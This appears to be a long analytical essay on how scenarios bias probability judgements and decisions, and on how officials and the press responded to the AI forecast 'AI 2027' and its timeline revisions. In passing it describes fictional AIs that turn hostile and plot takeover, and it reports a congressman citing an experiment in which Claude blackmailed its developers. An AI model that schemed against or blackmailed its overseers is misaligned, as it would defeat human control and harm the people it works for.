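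A story can therefore double an estimate, triple it or leave it unchanged, depending on its content, so a simple correction such as halving every scenario's apparent probability won't work.

### Imagining an outcome

Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll suggested that people recall an event more easily once they have pictured it, and take that ease as a sign that it is likely. This mechanism, *availability*, is simpler than the one earlier researchers had proposed, in which people talk themselves into an outcome by inventing reasons for it.

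Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect for personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners in Arizona imagined using cable television, while others only heard about its benefits. Weeks later, about 47% of those who had imagined it had subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The exercise may have increased subscriptions by making people want cable television more, but desire presumably doesn't explain the result for arrests.

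Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, gave people information either as statistics or as stories about single cases, and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. The effect of the statistics on beliefs faded by 73% over the day, while the effect of the stories faded by 32%. If scenarios work the same way, readers will remember the plot of a scenario after they have forgotten the probability printed next to it.

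### Splitting a possibility into parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for many such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

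P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main assumption is that naming the parts of a broad description usually increases its support and never reduces it. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each part more prominent. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, Stanford students judged that a randomly chosen death had a 58% chance of being from natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

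Support theory also predicts when a person's probabilities will add up to more than 100%. Suppose an official is considering three possible policies: a race, a slowdown and a treaty. Each has a support of 2 when she thinks about it specifically. When she judges one policy, she lumps the other two together as "anything else", a vague description that has a support of only 3 instead of 4. She gives each policy a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40%, for a total of 120%. If there are only two possibilities, she has nothing to lump together, so the theory predicts that her probabilities will add up to exactly 100%.

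### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect people who forecast politics for a living. He had collected predictions from about 280 experts over about two decades, a study described in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The foxes forecast better, but Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports an exception in an exercise that should have suited them.

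Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, so Tetlock had experts work through many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand. Afterwards, the average expert gave Canada's possible futures a combined probability of 158%. The stories had become increasingly specific, such as one in which Quebec secedes and the rest of the country then fragments, with the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario and Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States. Each path seemed believable while the experts were thinking about it, and they found it hard to keep all the others in mind.

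The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were affected most. They knew enough to imagine every scenario in convincing detail and were open-minded enough to take each one seriously. Hedgehogs were less affected because they stubbornly dismissed the odd possibilities.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios than it looks. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to make forecasts less accurate. The same exercise might have helped experts on the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. The total of 158% is stronger evidence against scenarios, because it would have been wrong whatever had happened to Canada.

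Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't fully remove the bias. A hypothetical expert might start by giving Canada a 70% chance of surviving and a 30% chance of breaking up. After an hour of break-up stories, she still puts survival at 70%, but her probabilities for the various ways Canada could break up now add up to 88%. Dividing each probability by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% but leaves break-up at 56%, nearly double her original estimate. To correct the bias, she would have to ask whether the stories had taught her anything new.

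Training can help somewhat. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteer forecasters to different kinds of training. The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, encouraged people to imagine more futures, but also taught them to use decision trees and warned them against predicting too much change or giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. In the tournament's first year, forecasters with this training were more accurate than those with none.

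Forecasters trained in probability instead did better still. They learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The differences were modest. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training in the first week of a question. The experiment shows that people can practise imagining more futures without becoming worse forecasters, at least if someone warns them about the usual mistakes, but it can't show which part of the scenario training worked. In the second year, the team kept only the probability training.

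### Anchoring on a date or a number

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number, date or story to pull later judgements towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number had come from a wheel. Anchoring has replicated very well, unlike many classic findings in psychology. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated several well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people and found strong anchoring effects on questions such as the height of Mount Everest.

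The date in a scenario, unlike a number on a wheel, is some evidence of what its authors believe. Readers may be sensible to move their estimates towards 2027 after reading a careful argument for 2027. It becomes an error when they move further than the argument justifies, or when the authors chose the date partly for the sake of the story, as they did with the end of the pause in *AI 2040*.

Conditional forecasts can act as anchors too. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judging how likely a cause and its effect are to occur together start from the probability of the effect if the cause occurs. In the health survey, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. The students who made the error gave lower answers, so they hadn't simply confused the two questions,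 but starting from the conditional probability could have raised their estimates.

This may be the most important error to watch for in policy branches. The estimates for Plan A, for example, imply only a 4–17% chance that governments adopt something like it and avoid catastrophe. Someone who has just read a long, detailed account of the plan working may estimate a figure much closer to 85%, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if governments adopt it.

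### What a second branch changes

None of these experiments used a story that branches at a policy decision, so applying them to *AI 2027* requires inference. Some are still relevant to whether a second ending helps.

A second ending should weaken the effect of imagining only one outcome. Carroll's students each pictured one winner, whereas a reader of both endings pictures a takeover and a world in which people keep control. In a similar test, Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained why one outcome might happen came to think it more likely, but that explaining another outcome as well reduced this bias, even when the two weren't opposites. This worked only if they found the alternative plausible. The slowdown ending may therefore do little to reduce the bias in readers who share the MIRI reviewer's view that it depends on miracles.

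Both endings of *AI 2027* assume that progress is fast, that Agent-4 is hostile and that somebody catches it, so the second ending offers no alternative to the story before the vote. If that shared part were the ten-step story with an 11% chance, and each outcome of the vote were equally likely, the story up to and including either outcome would have a chance of about 5%. Readers who argue about which ending is more realistic may forget to question what the endings share, including the year. A branch that leaves the main story earlier, such as one in which AI progress stalls in 2026, would do more to reduce readers' anchoring on the shared story.

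Readers can easily divide 100% between two endings, racing and slowing down, so they may not notice that the author left out an option such as a treaty. In Tetlock's exercise, the impossible total of 158% at least made the error visible. Adding more branches would bring in the missing options, but it would also bring back the problem in Tetlock's exercise, because readers would assign probability to each new story without lowering their estimates for the others.

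Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to overestimate the chance that a plan succeeds through a chain of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance that it fails in one of many unlikely ways. Suppose ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of ruining a slowdown. The slowdown then fails about 40% of the time, although no single problem is likely enough to deserve a chapter. The race ending is also a chain of steps, since Agent-4's plan has to succeed. Readers may therefore overestimate the probability of both endings and neglect messier futures in which neither the humans nor the AIs get what they planned.

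Authors can guard against several of these errors by presenting the branches as counts. In the earlier invented case of a government that slows down with a probability of 0.2, the figures would look like this:

| Of 100 futures that reach the decision | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The government slows down in 20 | 2 | 18 |
| The government races in 80 | 32 | 48 |

The health survey suggests that this format would help, because readers can see each group inside the larger one. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman's results suggest that counts help much less when readers see only one group, so readers need to see the whole table at once. The table should also have a row for futures that never reach the decision. If the story leading up to the decision had ten steps at 80% each, 89 out of 100 futures would belong in that row.

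## Do people decide better after working with scenarios?

People can misjudge how likely a story is and still make a better decision because they read it. A port manager who reads a flood scenario may overestimate the chance of a flood but buy pumps that were worth buying anyway. So experiments on how people judge probability can't settle whether scenarios are useful. Other researchers have studied the choices people make after working with scenarios.

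A decision can be better in several ways. The decision-maker may be less biased, so that rewording the question no longer changes her answer. She may choose a *robust* option, which does reasonably well in many futures. Her confidence may match how often she is right. Or the decision may turn out well. One of these improvements doesn't guarantee another, since a reckless bet can pay off and a manager can become more confident without being right more often. Most of the experiments measured only one or two of these improvements, and hardly any followed a real decision until its results came in.

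Companies adopted scenario planning long before anyone tested it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, note that 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it by 1981, but their search found only three experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement, all with students.

### Two early experiments on confidence

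Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. MBA students each chose a business issue and forecast a related quantity, such as a company's market share. They gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a student might have widened a market share range from 18–22% to 14–27%.

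Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning uses one bias to counteract another. People tend to rule out too many possibilities, but the conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story about an extreme outcome seem more likely than it is.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people no scenario, one scenario or two conflicting ones, then asked them to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

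Phadnis and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, so Schoemaker's students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering a second time. His students also knew more about their topics.

But the two experiments also measured different things. Schoemaker measured *uncertainty*, the range of values a person considers possible. Kuhn and Sniezek measured that too, but their main result concerns *confidence*, how sure a person is that her forecast is right. A student could widen her range for Chicago's murders from 400–600 to 300–800 and also feel surer of her forecast, because she now has reasons for it. So the results may be compatible, and scenarios may both widen the range of values people consider possible and make them more confident in their forecasts.

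Neither change is an improvement in itself. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten, so wider ranges are better only if the old ones contained it less often than that. Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts can't all be checked until 2046.

Schoemaker's explanation has not held up well so far. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) reported that they had failed to reproduce his finding in a similar experiment, and that Phadnis and colleagues hadn't reproduced it either. Schoemaker objected that comparisons between the experiments have to allow for their differences. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that his 1993 paper lacked the detail needed to do so. Both sides agree that his experiments never tested the explanation directly.

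A change of wording may widen people's ranges more reliably than a story does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 British and other English-speaking graduates diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths and house prices. They then asked for a high and a low value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". For house prices, starting from a median of about £264,000, the average gap between the two values depended on the word and on how complicated the diagram was:

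| Word in the question | Average gap between high and low values |
|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000–85,000 |
| Plausible | £83,000–100,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000–213,000 |

Scenario planners ask for "plausible" rather than "probable" extremes because they expect the word to make people consider a wider range of outcomes. In this experiment, it widened the ranges only slightly for house prices, and the difference for deaths could have been chance. So when a report calls a policy branch plausible, meaning only that it deserves study, many readers are likely to take it as probable. The participants worked alone online for about 20 minutes and made no decisions, so the experiment can't show whether wider ranges would have helped them.

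### Decisions that felt better and decisions that were worse

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. A manager with this bias may approve a plan when told it saves 200 of 600 jobs but reject it when told it cuts 400. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

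An experiment that measured quality objectively had a worse result. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, had 68 business students plan the production of six phones and tablets. The students saw 20 weeks of past sales for each product. The researchers had generated these figures as random variation around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast for the following week was always 125. Two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language:

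| What the students saw | Average forecast error | Expected total sales | Average share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales only | 16.9 units | 665 units | 44.9% |
| Past sales and mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 628 units | 42.2% |
| Past sales and strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 643 units | 42.6% |

The students with scenarios apparently believed whichever one fitted the latest sales figure and discounted the other. People tend to read too much into the latest figure even without scenarios. In the steadier sales series, for each unit the latest figure was above the average, students' forecasts rose by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 units with them. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Yet the students who received them rated their usefulness for forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5.

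That rating is a good reason to distrust self-reported quality, including in Meissner and Wulf's experiment. But the task was close to the worst case for scenarios, because sales never really changed and a student who took either story seriously could only do worse. Scenario planners mostly work on questions where the past may be a poor guide, and an experiment with a sudden fall in demand might have favoured the students who had read about one. Still, authors who publish a hopeful and a frightening ending can't rely on readers to balance them, since readers may believe whichever one fits the latest news.

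### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people closer to important decisions. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies that wanted advice on highways, rail lines, ports and other freight infrastructure for the next 30 years. The participants included freight company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies told them their answers would inform real plans.

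At a state transport department and an ocean port, the experts first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of occupations in each group. Each expert read a single scenario, watched a video about it and discussed its implications with the group. The experts then divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They answered the original questions again. After lunch they saw all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted, and answered a third time.

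Their overall confidence hardly changed. At the port, it averaged 81% both before the workshop and at the end. But 69% of the individual judgements there changed, as did 55% at the state department. Even if these changes were improvements, they could cancel out in the average. An expert who finds that a rail line would be useful in every scenario should become surer of it, and one who finds that its value depends on the scenario should become less sure.

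After reading one scenario, experts tended to favour investments that suited it. Among the port judgements that changed at this stage, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements, against an overall rate of 71%.

The study had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so some answers might have changed even without the scenario. The researchers also classified investments as useful or wasteful by the group's own vote, and an expert may recommend a rail line only because she has just praised it or heard colleagues praise it.

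In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide on projects later. After the experts worked with several scenarios, the share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%. That seems a sensible response to uncertainty, but the experts could see from the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

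### Reading only one branch

If the port result carries over to AI scenarios, a reader's views on policy will depend partly on which ending she reads. An official who reads only the race ending of *AI 2027* will probably think better of measures that would have helped there, such as giving outside researchers access to a company's models. She may think worse of a scheme to retrain workers over 20 years, which would be useless in that story but valuable if AI progress stalled. Reading the slowdown ending as well wouldn't improve her opinion of the scheme, because superintelligence arrives within a few years in both endings.

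Showing readers several branches can distort their forecasts. In the experiment reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people estimated what would follow from a given scenario. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts, in the direction of the scenario they were judging, and were more confident in them. A reader of both endings might therefore expect more safety from a slowdown and more danger from a race than if she had judged each by itself. She would then overestimate the difference between the branches, which is the figure a minister needs for a vote. Having a separate group of readers judge each ending would avoid this.

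Most readers also take no part in developing the scenarios, which may be the most helpful part of the process. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) develops a theory of how scenario planning changes managers' thinking, but the theory covers only managers who take part in a workshop, not those who just read a report of the results. Goodwin and colleagues mention that some researchers have found people become less overconfident when they write their own scenarios. Nearly everyone who knows *AI 2027* has only read it or heard about it, so a benefit found in workshops might not reach them. The people who played its tabletop exercises are more like workshop participants.

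### Choosing a robust policy

After lunch, the transport experts looked for investments that were useful in all or most of the scenarios and wasteful in none. *Robust decision making* is a systematic way to do this. Analysts test each policy against many futures and look for one that does acceptably in nearly all of them, as in the approach that Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues recommended for climate policy. They often compare policies by regret, as Shell's managers did. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any policy could have achieved in that future.

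Suppose a government has to decide how many fish boats may catch. These invented figures give the fishery's income in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | Fish stock declines | Fish stock stays the same | Fish stock grows | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fixed limit | 10 (40) | 80 (0) | 120 (0) | 40 |
| Low fixed limit | 50 (0) | 55 (25) | 60 (60) | 60 |
| Limit adjusted every year | 45 (5) | 70 (10) | 100 (20) | 20 |

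The adjustable limit is the robust choice because it comes within $20 million of the best policy in each of the three futures, though it is never the best itself.

A government that trusted its forecasters might choose differently. If they gave the three futures probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the average incomes would be:

High limit: 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 120 = $78 million

Adjustable limit: 0.2 × 45 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = $74 million

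The robust policy costs $4 million on average, like an insurance premium. But if the forecasters have underestimated the danger and the true probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the adjustable limit comes out ahead, $69 million to $64 million. Robustness is therefore worth paying for when the forecast is unreliable or a collapse would be hard to recover from, but it wastes money when the forecast is good.

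Real analyses use far more than three futures. Analysts can simulate thousands on a computer, then search for what the failures have in common. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of this called *scenario discovery*, which defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Statistical algorithms find these sets in the simulation results. For the high limit, the scenario might be "warm water and weak enforcement". Scenario discovery is a useful alternative to asking an author which futures seem plausible, because it finds the futures that would give the government reason to change its plan.

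The same kind of table also shows what a pair of policy branches leaves out. Agent-4 is hostile in both endings of *AI 2027*, so a reader can't work out the regret from slowing down if the AI were harmless. Without that, she can't tell which policy is more robust.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested whether scenarios lead people to make robust choices. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty, using a decision support tool that encouraged them to explore many options. The tool presented best-estimate probabilities in the forecast condition and alternative scenarios in the scenario condition, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's page about the project.

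Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the group using scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than the group using a single forecast. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This experiment is the most relevant one for deciding between a single forecast and a set of branches, because it compared the two directly on the same task.

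Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how good the probabilities were. A participant who saw a 20% chance of decline in the fishery and chose the high limit would have made a reasonable decision, though not a robust one. Attention to worst cases helps people who would otherwise ignore them, but it can also lead people to give up too much to avoid an unlikely danger. The fishery was also hypothetical, so nobody lost income by being cautious. A government that slows AI gives up real benefits and perhaps a lead over a rival, and its officials might be less willing to accept those losses than the participants were.

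### Evidence from real organisations

Research inside organisations has mostly relied on self-reports. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) surveyed 170 people at ten American organisations, from line workers to executives, before and after scenario workshops. Afterwards, participants tended to report relying more on intuition. The survey covered habits and didn't assess any decisions, so it is unclear whether this change was good or bad.

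Scenarios can also affect a decision by changing how expert their presenters seem. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, studied teams that pitch projects with best-case and worst-case cash-flow forecasts. When the two cases were close together, decision-makers were more confident in the team's expertise and more likely to choose an ambitious project over a routine one. This gives teams a reason to hide their uncertainty. An AI forecaster who honestly publishes a wide range may likewise seem less expert than one who gives a single year.

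Evidence about public officials is especially thin. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluations of scenario planning in the public and private sectors and said there was too little research on how scenarios influence policymakers. It warned that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the people concerned or have no secure place in the organisation. The review *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* describes the wider field as "Populist Science", with high practical relevance and low rigour, and criticises its reliance on practitioners' often biased accounts of their own work. The case histories of Shell and Mont Fleur also rely on such accounts.

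Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it. A randomised trial would avoid this problem but would need many decisions. If scenario planning raised the share of investments that succeed from 50% to 60%, a large improvement, researchers would need nearly 400 investments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. By comparison, the port had 15 investments to consider and a planning horizon of 30 years.

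The claim that scenarios lead to better results has hardly been tested. There is better evidence that they shift people's choices towards options that suit the futures they have read about and, at least in the fishery experiment, towards options that still work well in bad futures. The harm in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment is as well documented as any of the benefits, though it comes from a short exercise with students, as does much of the favourable evidence.

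A more practical trial could stop well before the final results. Researchers could randomly assign some agencies to receive a forecast and others a set of scenarios, then record which plans each agency changed, delayed or cancelled over two or three years. They could also test the plans against futures that neither group had seen. Agencies that had learned to look for weaknesses in their plans should do better on that test than agencies that had only adapted their plans to the scenarios they read.

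## How have readers and governments responded to AI scenarios?

Officials have been reading AI scenarios without waiting for such a trial. Anyone who wants to know what the scenarios did to them has to rely on interviews, hearings and press reports, which can support four very different claims:

| Level of influence | Evidence it needs | Where *AI 2027* stands |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reads the scenario | The reader's own word, or readership figures | Vice President Vance read it, as did many AI researchers and journalists |
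| Somebody cites it | A speech, document or interview that refers to it | Vance did so in an interview, and the press did so often |
| It changes what somebody believes | That person's views before and after, or a comparison with similar people who didn't read it | Likely for many readers, but best documented for its own authors |
| It changes a decision | A record of what the decision-maker favoured beforehand, and a document or participant that credits the scenario | One author reports that it brought people into AI safety work; not established for any government |

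Citing a scenario doesn't guarantee that it will change policy. George Ball cited the SIGMA war games to his boss in 1964, and the United States bombed North Vietnam anyway. A minister can also cite a scenario to support a decision she has already made. And a scenario can change a decision by someone who never read it, if an adviser passes on the idea without naming the source.

### What Vance said

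In his May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, Vance said he had "actually read the paper". Douthat asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause, and that Americans would then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance read *AI 2027* and referred to it, though he didn't base an argument on it. It is much less clear whether it changed his mind. He had already brought up the arms race before Douthat asked about a pause, and American officials had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for years.

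In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His answer to Douthat, "I don't know", sounds more open to slowing down. But Douthat had asked about AI that was already getting out of control, and a pause is easier to support in that situation than in the one Vance was addressing in Paris. He might have given Douthat the same answer in February.

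### A warning about AI or about China?

In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a critic argued that readers mostly took it as a cautionary tale about competition with China rather than unsafe AI, and cited Vance's answer as an example. The critic blamed the writing. The arms race drives the plot, and the Chinese AI betrays its makers in both endings while the American one can turn out loyal, which makes AI safety and an American victory look like the same goal. The critic added that policymakers who had to choose between a pause and beating China would always choose beating China.

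Another participant read the same interview as a success. Washington's default response to any new technology is that America must beat China to it, so Vice President Vance moved some way from that default by not dismissing a pause. The two participants agree about what Vance said, but the critic judged it by what they thought the scenario should achieve rather than by the usual politics.

Vance's fear of China ruling over Americans with the help of AI doesn't match either ending. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs kill almost everyone, and in the slowdown ending the United States prevails. Vance may have had that fear before he read the scenario. Or he may have worked out for himself what could happen if the United States slowed down and the merger of computing power never took place, in which case the branch that mattered most to the scenario's most powerful reader was missing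 from it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that they weren't recommending a race. They wrote in a footnote that they were not hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped their story would not come true. Kokotajlo later added that *AI 2027* depicts an incompetent government under the sway of corporate lobbyists, and said that the team was working on a branch with a competent one. The argument came up again when Richard Ngo objected to *AI 2040*'s emphasis on a race with China. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas Larsen answered that people in Washington think and talk in those terms, so a scenario has to acknowledge them.

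That is a reasonable defence of the realism, but accepting it means accepting part of the critic's point. Officials will find it easier to accept a scenario that starts from what they already believe about China, and the scenario may also strengthen that belief.

### In Congress

Members of Congress have raised many of the same concerns as *AI 2027*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 where Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its own AI. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research, and Seth Moulton suggested something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

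The members could have got these ideas from sources other than *AI 2027*, although the hearing took place less than three months after it came out. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed its developers. Transformer also noted a similar burst of interest in the spring of 2023, two years before the scenario was published.

Kokotajlo addressed a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate their own research, and he put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If they did, he said, humans would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. This is close to the situation in *AI 2027* just before its committee votes,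 without the invented names or the endings.

The success of *AI 2027* may well have helped Kokotajlo get that seat. But he had also worked on AI forecasting at OpenAI and resigned partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, which would interest a Senate subcommittee even without the scenario. This kind of influence works through the author's reputation, so a search for citations of the scenario would miss it.

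Senators also had other sources of information about AI. Two weeks earlier, Bernie Sanders had arranged a private briefing for both parties, announced in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The planned speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, none of whom co-wrote *AI 2027*.

### How the date became the message

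Kokotajlo and colleagues added the second ending to AI 2027 partly so that readers wouldn't think them more confident than they were, co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The title made this harder. Lifland said it was one reason so many people focused on when AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive, more than the team had expected. Some readers fixed on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median estimate.

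The press did much the same. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, ran in the *New York Times* under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline included the year and the bad ending, but not that the story branched or that the year was uncertain.

The authors had never agreed on a year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of their medians for AGI, which they define as AI better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task:

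| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (work on the first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland, who wrote most of the first draft, began with a median 11 years later than Kokotajlo's. AI 2027 needed a single date, so it took its overall timeline from Kokotajlo. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a great deal of work, so the team made few changes. The title was defensible because they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but the date in a detailed scenario can lag behind its authors' beliefs because of the work needed to rewrite it.

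The November 2025 note explained that 2027 had been the most likely year, not the median, but later press coverage was still confused. At the end of December, the team published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the experts had pushed back their predicted date for catastrophe. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project listed three mistakes in this coverage: some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, some compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some attributed the model's default results to Kokotajlo, although those results used Lifland's numbers.

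Comparing a most likely year with a median makes a revision look bigger than it is. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030. The delay looks like about three and a half years if that median is compared with 2027, which was the most likely year in April 2025.

In April 2026, however, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in August.

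The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, gives the group's current position. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Earlier in the year, Lifland had put Kokotajlo's probability for AGI by then at about 20%.

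Nine days later, the defence news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, whose full headline adds that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". The headline is more careful than those of 2025, but it gives only the early end of the range. It also leaves out that the November update is a conditional forecast, which assumes no large deliberate slowdown, and that a government could change this condition.

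A reader who followed only the headlines would have been certain about 2027, then believed it had been postponed, then become alarmed again. The authors first thought 2027 fairly likely, then less likely, and then more likely than they had when the scenario came out. People who fixed on the year in the title may turn out to be right. But an official who relaxed in January 2026 because the experts had "delayed" AI would have lost most of a year of preparation because one uncertain forecast had replaced another.

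### Whose beliefs changed?

Lifland told AXRP that the attention *AI 2027* received was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards accepting that powerful AI could come soon. He also thought that people who entered AI safety because of the scenario probably understood the danger more clearly than if they had entered another way. Entering a new field is a decision, so this is evidence of influence at the highest level, though on careers rather than policy. It is also the impression of an author who mostly hears from people the scenario reached.

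A survey would be better evidence, but only if researchers asked people for their views first and then randomly chose who read the scenario. People who choose to read a long scenario about AI probably worry about AI already, so finding that they worry more than non-readers would be weak evidence that the scenario worried them. A survey like the one before and after *The Day After* would at least show whether the same people changed their answers.

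So far, the best-documented changes in belief are the authors' own. Two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, found faults in the model behind the dates, and the team corrected it. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. He still disagreed with titotal's view that such exercises have little value. This exchange is a good reason to publish detailed forecasts, since nobody could have found those errors in a vague one.

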